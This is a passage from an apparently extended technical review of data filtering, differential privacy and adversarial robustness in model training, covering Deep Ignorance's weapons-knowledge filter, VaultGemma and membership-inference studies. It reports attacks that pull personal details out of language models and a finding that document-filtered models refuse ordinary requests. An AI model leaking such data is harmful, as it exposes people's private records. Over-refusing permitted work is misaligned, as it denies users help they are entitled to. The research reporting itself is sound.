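Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size give noisier results and memorise less than larger ones. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote based on *New York Times* articles, their unrestricted model got 28.9 per cent right, whereas OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o got 89.8 per cent. Removing such articles from the training data could reduce accuracy more for a model that has learned more from them.

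Fan and colleagues also trained each model on only 100 billion tokens, although their restricted corpus holds about 4.5 trillion. The experiment therefore tests the loss of particular sources when there is plenty of other text to replace them. A developer who trains on everything available would also have 8 per cent less text to train on.

More specific tests showed some losses. On Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions, the restricted model did noticeably worse on facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases. It also did worse at recognising false statements written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical pages are a common source of tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

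The medical loss appeared in a different experiment. Fan and colleagues trained a model on the restricted corpus and restored the deleted pages on one subject near the end of training. They did this in a short run of 100 billion tokens and a long one of 1.7 trillion. In the table, PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and the other test is the part of Pinocchio on public health and science.

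| Pages put back | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science claims, short run | Health and science claims, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 61.4% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| News | 57.2% | 61.2% | 41.3% | 44.7% |
| Medicine | 57.0% | 63.0% | 42.1% | 46.9% |
| Maths and science | 56.6% | 61.6% | 41.6% | 45.6% |

After the long run, the medical pages raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, more than any other pages did. After the short run, they made little or no difference. This fits the suspicion that short training runs fail to reveal losses, though Fan and colleagues judge that, over Pinocchio as a whole, the gap became less prominent with longer training. The medical sites they put back hold about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, so the result doesn't show that a medical page improves a model more than a news page does.

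A developer of a general chatbot could reasonably conclude that honouring the refusals of January 2025 has little effect on performance. For a medical assistant, it would be reasonable to test this first.

 A loss of two points on medical questions could matter there, and a larger model might lose more.

Larger models have been trained under such rules. *Apertus* (2025), for instance, presents a set of language models as "open and compliant". Their scores alone don't show how much the restrictions reduce performance, and few developers will pay to train an unrestricted counterpart for comparison.

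### Personal details inside documents

Search patterns, or regular expressions, find personal details by their format and take the least computing of any method. One pattern finds email addresses by the @ sign, and another finds digits arranged like a phone number. Patterns can't reliably find names, and they miss phrases such as "the baker's daughter who lost a leg in the 2009 crash", which could identify someone to many people in her town. A trained recogniser uses the surrounding words to label likely names and places. It finds more personal details than patterns do, but takes more computing and makes more mistakes.

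A developer who removes a personal detail from a text has to decide what to put in its place. Deleting a name without replacing it can leave a broken sentence. A marker such as "NAME" keeps the sentence grammatical, but the model may learn to write the marker in its own output. An invented name reads naturally but may teach the model something false.

*KLUE* (2021), a set of tests and training data for Korean language models, handles personal details differently depending on the amount of text. In the small datasets for particular tasks, annotators reported sentences with personal details and the team discarded them. For simulated dialogues, the team put invented entries in the underlying database. The pretraining corpus was much larger, and reading it by hand would have been impractical. *KLUE* reports a trade-off between removing personal details from this corpus and the model's performance,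 and replaces only 16 types of detail that pattern matching can find, so most names presumably stayed in.

Removing names is a likely source of the trade-off because many useful facts depend on them. A model learns very little from "Marie Curie discovered polonium" once a marker has replaced the name. A recogniser can detect that "Marie Curie" is a person, but deciding whether a person is a public figure is harder. The recogniser may also mislabel the city of Florence as a woman's name.

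Even an accurate recogniser can remove more harmless text than personal details, because personal details are rare. In an invented example, one word in 1,000 is a personal detail, and a recogniser catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of other words. In a million words, it removes 950 personal details, misses 50, and also removes 4,995 harmless words. In a corpus of a trillion words, it would miss 50 million personal details. A stricter recogniser would miss fewer but remove more harmless text.

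Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, accordingly conclude that removing personal details, which they call scrubbing, reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it. They also describe a balance between limiting disclosure and keeping the dataset useful. They define three attacks by someone who can only send the model text and see its responses:

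- In extraction, the attacker gets the model to produce personal details from its training data.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with a detail missing and uses the model to fill it in.
- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates and uses the model to pick the right one.

A developer who checks only whether a model outputs phone numbers is testing for extraction but not inference. Someone's former employer, for example, might already have most of a sentence about them and a short list of possible diagnoses, which would make it much easier to infer the right one.

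Fan and colleagues' tests with newspaper articles give a rough idea of how much can still leak after a developer removes the source. They gave their models the first 256 tokens of each of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and compared the continuations with the originals. The longest run of matching text was on average 8 per cent shorter for the model trained without sources that had refused. The models copied little to begin with, and articles differ from personal details, but the small reduction is consistent with copies remaining elsewhere in the corpus.

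The restricted model also answered 27.5 per cent of the questions about these articles correctly, compared with 28.9 per cent for the unrestricted one. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge. With 1,000 questions, though, a difference of 1.4 points could be due to chance.

### Text on dangerous subjects

Developers can also remove text to keep a model from learning something harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to keep models from learning about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions.

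Their filter works in up to two steps:

1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of research papers on the subject. It flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove.

Without the second step, the filter removes every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. Most were probably harmless. The terms include "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and the scientific name of the tiger mosquito, so a page of advice on vaccines could easily contain two of them. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, it removed only 0.94 per cent of the main-stage documents. The classifier therefore scored nearly nine in ten of the documents that the term list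 removed as more likely harmless than not.

They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and they set a far lower threshold for their main tests with the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of scores measure knowledge related to biological weapons, so lower is better. The model is given four possible answers together in one of these tests and rates each answer separately in the other. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage.

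| Filter | Weapons-related, four options | Weapons-related, rated separately | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 |
| Term list only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 |
| Term list, with classifier in the final stage | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 |

The filters cut weapons-related knowledge to about the level of guessing on one test and part of the way to that level on the other. The term list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but adding the classifier in the final stage reduced this loss to 0.1 points. O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

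Some of the differences are clearly noise. LAMBADA rose by 7 points with one of the filters, although removing pages about viruses should hardly help a model complete a story passage. The same paper elsewhere gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.87, which would cut that gain to about 2 points. Using the classifier throughout also gave a lower MMLU score than using it only in the final stage, even though it removed less text. A difference of about one point on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that filtering does or does not reduce performance.

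The 1.7-point drop is also hard to explain by losses in biology alone. MMLU has 57 topics, and O'Brien and colleagues count four of them as biological. If all topics have equal weight, each of those four would have to fall by about 24 points to account for the drop. A topic with a typical score of 45 would then score worse than guessing. Either the term list also hurt performance outside biology, or the drop is partly chance.

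Even the most compute-intensive filtering used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, because a little of the remaining text was repeated. As with Fan and colleagues' models, the comparison therefore shows the effect of losing certain documents rather than of less training.

A model trained on filtered data can still use the omitted information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a chatbot that can search the web could presumably find and repeat someone's address even if the address was left out of its training data.

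### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents discards harmless text along with the harmful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing individual tokens discards less harmless text. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

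The document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23 per cent of all documents contained no medical tokens. Filtering out whole documents therefore removes a lot of unrelated text and still leaves medical tokens in most of the documents that remain.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. One replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The other, called loss masking, leaves the token in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict it. In both cases the model still learns from the rest of the document.

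Replacing tokens removed far more medical ability than filtering out documents. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on a smaller model, token filtering also harmed the prediction of biology text less for the same loss on medical text.

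Performance on biology also fell slightly in the multiple-choice tests, while performance on other sciences and the humanities did not. Token filtering preserved biology no better than document filtering in those tests, so its advantage is mainly in how well the models predict text. The loss in biology is unsurprising because the definition of medicine included human physiology, immunology and virology. Stricter filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, lowered performance on everything.

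Filtering can also affect over-refusal. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters documents and then adds safety training should test their combined effect.

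Without that refusal training, a filtered model may answer confidently about a subject that was filtered out of its training. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A multiple-choice test would only mark such an answer wrong, and would not measure the risk that a user might believe it.

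Token filtering looks well suited to personal details, which are often a few words in an otherwise useful page. A developer can replace a phone number with a placeholder, much as it would a medical term, and keep the rest of the page. Loss masking would be a poor choice because the developer would still hold the personal details and feed them to the model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through training, so a developer should remove personal details before training begins.

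## Training with differential privacy, alone and alongside adversarial training

Removing personal data before training doesn't protect the records that remain, because the trained model can still reveal them. Having fewer records may even make this worse. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained an ordinary classifier on a random fifth of CIFAR-10, then used its confidence to guess whether pictures had been in the training set. Half of them had, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Their guesses were right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a classifier trained on the whole collection. The two classifiers used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

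Making the remaining records less detailed helps only partly, because an attacker can often infer what is missing. Differential privacy applies to every record, including those that no one has recognised as sensitive.

### One private training step

The usual method is called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of B examples.
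2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how a change in that parameter would affect the loss on that example.
3. Clip each gradient, by scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every number in the average, and use the result to update the parameters.

If the clipping limit is 1, the noisy average is

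$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\operatorname{clip}(g_i)+\frac{\sigma}{B}\,z$$

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i, z is a list of random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to a fifth of its size and leaves one of length 0.5 alone. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the noise only has to hide a change of that size.

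Larger batches help because the noise in the average is σ divided by B. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with a σ of 0.614 and a B of about 518,000, so the noise in each step has a total length of about 0.04 across all the parameters. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, that length would be about 19. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, so the noise would drown out what the model was meant to learn from that batch.

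Increasing the batch size eventually stops helping. Larger batches include each record more often, so the developer needs a somewhat larger σ for the same protection, and each step takes more computation.

### What ε and δ mean

Differential privacy also uses the symbol ε, but for a privacy budget that has nothing to do with how far an attacker may alter a picture. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. For any set O of models that training might produce, it requires

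$$\Pr[\text{model from }D\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model from }D'\in O]+\delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so no result of training can be more than 7.4 times as likely with someone's record as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise this to at most 88 per cent. An attacker who starts at 1 per cent can reach at most about 7 per cent.

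These limits hold for any attack, including those not yet invented, so actual attacks usually achieve much less. The δ, about one in nine billion for VaultGemma, allows for rare cases that break the limit.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe the model as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2. Google also filtered certain personal information out of the training text, so the model combines differential privacy with some data minimisation.

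Sinha and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They took about a million passages from that data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched the original exactly or nearly. They detected no matches from VaultGemma, but found some from every earlier and later Gemma model they tested.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All scores are percentages.

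| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where it scores almost 9 points below GPT-2. Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma loses the most on TriviaQA, which requires the model to recall facts rather than choose from a list. Its score there is little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's.

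Differential privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is from a later generation, while VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's training data and much of its recipe. Isolating the effect of privacy would require a model with the same size, data and computing as VaultGemma but trained without differential privacy, and Google doesn't report one. The closest available model is Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is about twice as large.

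Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had each model write encyclopedia articles, then used another language model to split the articles into claims and check them against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.3 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2, 49.4 and 51.9 per cent. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 2 instead of Gemma 3 removes only a small part of the gap, though Gemma 2's greater size must account for some of the rest. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent on the science topics, even though the Wikipedia articles on them all appeared after its release.

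VaultGemma's guarantee is also limited because it covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a whole document or all of a person's data. Google's program packed short documents together and split long ones, so a long medical history could fill several sequences. The program also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Under differential privacy, the privacy budgets of several records add up. If the same sequence appears three times, the effective ε is 6, and an attacker who was 50 per cent sure that the sequence was in the training data can become 99.8 per cent sure, instead of 88. Someone whose address is on hundreds of web pages therefore has practically no formal protection for it.

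### Exchanging computing, data and privacy

A developer can compensate for the noise with more computing or more people's data, within limits. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these trade-offs by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate the loss for other combinations of computing, ε and number of people, with each person contributing one piece of text.

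The table gives the estimated loss once there is so much computing that adding more would hardly help.

| People in the training data | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 4 | Loss at ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

With data from 10 million people and an ε of 64, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee, the loss is 1.66. With data from 100 million people, the same loss is possible at an ε of 4, using the same amount of computation (4.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations). Having ten times as many people therefore allows a sixteenfold cut in ε without increasing the loss, and the same ratio holds elsewhere in the table.

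If the developer cuts ε to 4 but keeps the dataset at 10 million people, the loss rises to 2.81. The probability that the model assigns to the right answer for a typical missing word drops from about 19 to 6 per cent. More computing won't reverse this drop, because it stops helping beyond about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the amount that is useful with the larger dataset.

This puts differential privacy in conflict with horizontal minimisation. Cutting the records from 10 million people to 1 million while keeping ε at 4 raises the loss from 2.81 to 4.62. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, even with a fairly generous ε of about 10. Training would strongly limit what the model could reveal about each person, but someone would first have to collect all of their text.

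Private training also changes the best balance between model size and training text for a given amount of computing. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best ordinary one has about 10 billion. The private model is smaller because it needs far more training text per parameter to average out the noise. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma's batch size and 100,000 training steps work out to about 53,000 tokens per parameter, or roughly four passes through its 13 trillion training tokens.

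These estimates come from one kind of model and one dataset, and rest on the assumption that batch size matters only through its effect on the noise. McKenna and colleagues found that this assumption isn't quite true and couldn't fully explain why. Still, an adapted version of their method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1 per cent, so the method seems to work at least slightly beyond the sizes they tested.

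### Progress in 2026

Research in 2026 has narrowed parts of the performance gap, mainly where training relies heavily on public data or the privacy guarantee covers less. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose public training text that suits a private task without revealing much about the private data. At an ε of 1, this lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by about 13 per cent compared with an even mixture of public sources. *DP-OPD* (2026) proposes training a small private model with guidance from a larger, fixed one, so that only the small model needs DP-SGD.

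For images, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 1. DP-SGD had reached 56.4 per cent with a network that scores over 95 per cent in ordinary training. But the new method protects only the images, whereas DP-SGD also protects their labels, which in a collection of medical scans might be diagnoses.

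Fine-tuning a public model with differential privacy seems to reduce performance much less than private training from scratch, but the figures need careful reading. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. The table shows the percentage of correct claims in the fine-tuned model's writing on the same topics.

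| GPT-J 6B | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 6.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which had itself gained only 4 to 5 points. At an ε of 16, private fine-tuning keeps about a fifth of the gain on AI topics and two-fifths on science. At an ε of 8, the gain on AI topics disappears. A developer who uses private fine-tuning to teach a model new facts could therefore see very little improvement. The model seemed to retain the facts it had learned from public text.

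Differential privacy inevitably loses some rare facts, because hiding each record also hides any fact that appears in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues tested how much repetition helps, using the capitals of invented countries. Without noise, a small pretrained model learned capitals that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at an ε of 13 or below, it learned none even with 60 appearances. The invented facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, so a large dataset with large batches would probably give better results.

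Average scores can also conceal larger losses for small groups, as with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digits.

### How adversarial training exposes its data

Adversarial training tends to make membership inference easier. Song and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers with a method that exploits their robustness. The attacker alters a picture within the perturbation budget and guesses that it was in the training set if the model remains confident of the right label. Song and colleagues also ran the same test on the unaltered picture, and the table gives the better of the two results. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is measured at the perturbation budget used in training.

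| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Membership guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | – | 57.43% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.74% | 82.20% | 66.54% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 91.19% | 70.03% | 72.43% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 87.25% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 87.99% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

The attacker's advantage over random guessing is about 3.5 times as large with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 8/255 as with ordinary training. On a face-photograph dataset, one defence multiplied it by 4.5. Even a budget of 2/255, which lowers clean accuracy by only 1.3 points, more than doubles the advantage on CIFAR-10.

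The leak comes largely from overfitting. The model trained at 8/255 withstood attacks on 96 per cent of its training pictures but only 47 per cent of the test pictures, and the attacker looks for this difference. Adversarial training also trains the model to keep its answer steady throughout a region around each training picture, which increases that picture's influence. When Song and colleagues removed individual pictures and retrained, the robust model's confidence on them changed more than the ordinary model's.

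TRADES overfitted less, withstanding attacks on 76 per cent of its training pictures, and leaked less with almost the same clean and robust accuracy. Developers worried about privacy would therefore benefit from comparing training methods before giving up on robustness. Robust models that fitted their training data poorly showed no increase in leakage. On pictures of clothing, three defences with a mathematical proof of robustness kept the privacy attacker's accuracy close to 50 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 92 per cent to between 74 and 86 per cent.

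Song and colleagues' test may exaggerate the practical risk, because half of the candidate pictures were in the training set. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue that tests should assume at most one candidate in ten is a member, and should use models whose developers have taken steps against overfitting. If one candidate in ten were a member and the attacker erred equally often on members and non-members, the 75.67 per cent accuracy against the adversarially trained model would mean that only about 26 per cent of the pictures identified as members were correctly identified, compared with 13 per cent for the ordinary model.

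Song and colleagues mostly used the same confidence threshold for every picture. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) points out that setting a separate threshold for each record makes the attack much stronger. The increase in risk caused by adversarial training is therefore better established than the absolute risk.

### Models trained for both

The simplest way to combine differential privacy with adversarial training is to adversarially alter each image in the batch, then clip the gradients and add noise as in ordinary private training. Bu, Li and Zhao proposed this in 2021. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) reports tests of the method on a small network, with an ε of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for the other two datasets.

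| Collection | Clean, private only | Clean, adversarial only | Clean, both | Robust, adversarial only | Robust, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94.67% | 99.11% | 94.70% | 94.59% | 73.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 81.85% | 85.72% | 72.50% | 76.71% | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.62% | 65.97% | 43.08% | 33.69% | 24.37% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined model's clean accuracy is 11.5 points lower than with privacy alone and 22.9 lower than with adversarial training alone. It also loses more than a quarter of the robustness that adversarial training provides. On the digits, the combined model matches the private model's clean accuracy, but robust accuracy drops by 21 points.

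The combined model did protect its data, as membership guesses were right only about 50 to 52 per cent of the time, much like those against the private model. Thakkar and colleagues are less sure about the formal guarantee, because the program that alters the pictures adds no noise of its own. This worry seems overstated for the version they tested, because each altered picture depends only on its original and on parameters that already contain noise, so clipping still limits each person's influence. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), using several altered copies of a picture greatly increases the time and memory needed, and the developer has to work out carefully how much of the privacy budget the copies use.

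Combining adversarial training with differential privacy may reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In one experiment, *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) reports test accuracies of 99.03 per cent for an ordinary model, 99.20 for a robust one, 96.10 for a private one and 94.43 for a model with both protections. The separate effects add up to a loss of about 2.8 points, but the combined model lost 4.6.

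Starting from a model trained on public data appears to greatly reduce the loss of accuracy. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports 90 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 2, and 72 per cent robust accuracy with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These figures are close to the averages for non-private defended models on the public leaderboard. The private model was also 9 points more robust than its non-private counterpart.

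That last comparison implies that the non-private model scored about 63 per cent under attack, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues tested at the same budget scored 0.00. Unless the public training made the model unusually robust, the attack was probably too weak. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) warns that private training can leave a model with gradients that mislead an attack, so that the model looks robust when it may be more vulnerable than an ordinary one.

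*Augment then Smooth* (2023) recommends training a private model from scratch with a few randomly noised copies of each picture instead of adversarial examples. The copies are added in a way that uses no extra privacy budget. The trained model then classifies many noisy copies of each new picture and takes the most common answer, a technique called randomised smoothing. This can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The paper's method outperformed much more complex ones, but it requires extra computing for every prediction as well as for training.

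## Adapting a protected model to new tasks and changing data

A company that buys an image classifier for its warehouse may later want it to recognise different products, work under different lighting, or keep up as packaging changes. A developer can test these abilities by comparing a protected model with its undefended counterpart:

- **Learning a new task:** train both models further on the same new examples and compare their accuracy.
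- **Coping with distribution shift:** test both models, without further training, on inputs from conditions that were missing from the training data.
- **Staying up to date:** retrain both models as data arrives and expires, then test them on data collected afterwards.

### Starting a new task from a robust model

In transfer learning, a developer takes a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained models were often better starting points than standard models, despite being less accurate on the first task. This was unexpected because models with higher accuracy on the first task usually do better on the second.

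They trained ImageNet classifiers without adversarial training and with it at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, then adapted them to 12 smaller image datasets. In one version, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer. In the other, they adjusted every parameter. The table gives some of the results, averaged over ten runs. All are clean accuracies, because they did not attack the adapted models.

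| New task | Final layer only, ordinary start | Final layer only, robust start | All parameters, ordinary start | All parameters, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
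| Average of all 12 tasks | 68.46% | 73.61% | 86.58% | 87.33% |

Starting from a robust model raised average accuracy by 5.2 points when the network was frozen, though about half of that gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. The gain was only 0.75 points when every parameter could change, which is the more common way to adapt a model.

The robust results use the best perturbation budget for each task, and a developer who picks a poor one can lose accuracy. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for the other collections. With a budget of 3, the DenseNet-161 network gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 after full adaptation but lost 2.7 on pets and 1.9 on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects.

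Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on the size of the details that separate the classes. If two classes differ in a single pixel, a model trained to ignore changes larger than that difference can't tell them apart. CIFAR pictures are tiny, so enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each detail over many pixels, and a larger budget does less harm. When they shrank the other collections to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, larger budgets suited those collections too. They regard this as supporting evidence rather than proof.

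Robust models can also help when the new images have no labels. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes a method that uses models adversarially trained with small perturbation budgets as teachers. It raised accuracy on one dataset from 72.20 to 79.42 per cent, although part of that gain may come from the method itself rather than the teachers' robustness.

According to Salman and colleagues, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports better clean accuracy when transferring from an ordinary ImageNet model than from a robust one. The choice of perturbation budget might explain why they found the opposite, since their gains from robust models depended on choosing it separately for each task.

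Data minimisation affects new tasks more predictably, because it fits the data to one purpose. Staab and colleagues built a decision tree to predict employment, which made ten of 16 census attributes unnecessary. An organisation that collected only the other six and later wanted to predict something else, such as commuting times, might have to question everyone again. Similarly, a language-model developer who left out medical websites may have to restore them before building a medical assistant.

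### Keeping robustness while fine-tuning

A robust model may not stay robust after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to use any pattern that predicts the right answer, including weak ones that an attacker can reverse. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, and describes models becoming more accurate on the new task but less robust as they learn such patterns.

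Fine-tuning can also remove robustness to blur, noise and bad weather. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) took networks trained to withstand these corruptions and fine-tuned all their parameters for CIFAR-10. Afterwards, an ordinary network withstood the corruptions best. Freezing the network preserved more of the protection. When they trained only the added layers to locate objects in pictures, noise reduced performance by 36 per cent for the ordinary network and by 16 per cent for one of the robust ones. Swin, a network with a different architecture, lost only 18 per cent without any robust training. Swin also did best when they fine-tuned all the parameters for this task, perhaps because fine-tuning can overwrite parameters but not an architecture. They also conclude that the robustness of adversarially trained networks doesn't transfer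 to new tasks.

A developer who needs robustness on a new task can start from a robust model and change little of it, or repeat adversarial training on the new data. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* compares these approaches on the CIFAR datasets. Transferring a robust ImageNet model was three times as fast as fine-tuning on adversarial examples and gave better clean accuracy but less robustness. With very few training images per class, transfer was better on every measure. This could suit an organisation that must limit its personal data, since the robust model can learn most of what it needs from public images.

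Adversarial fine-tuning is riskier when it starts from an ordinary model, which is what most developers have. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that such a model starts to learn the new task only late in training and can finish far less accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning, even at small perturbation budgets. The paper proposes varying the budget on a schedule during training. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) finds that methods that train only a few parameters fail or do much worse when they start from an ordinary model, and that training every parameter works best in that case. Starting from a robust model gives both high accuracy and high robustness.

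Whether a robust or an ordinary starting model works better seems to depend on the length of training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 1,440 combinations of network, training method and dataset, all with small training sets. Robust starting models did clearly better when training lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer. When training could adjust every parameter for 50 epochs, the best results often came from convolutional networks that had been given ordinary training on large labelled datasets. This fits the finding that ordinary models start learning late, because a short run may stop before they catch up. Each adversarial run takes about ten times as much computing as an ordinary one, so a small firm may well prefer to start with a robust model.

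### Updating only a few parameters

Adversarial fine-tuning may not need to change most of the network. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured how sensitive the loss on attacked images was to each parameter. In one network, 5 per cent of the parameters accounted for 67.7 per cent of the total sensitivity. Setting those parameters to zero in a trained model cut its robust accuracy from 43.60 to 3.70 per cent, whereas zeroing a random 5 per cent of parameters cut it to 39.48 per cent.

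The method finds these parameters in one epoch of adversarial training, then updates only them. The table compares it with full adversarial fine-tuning and with low-rank adapters like MixAT's. The network is ViT-B, an image model with 85 million parameters. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

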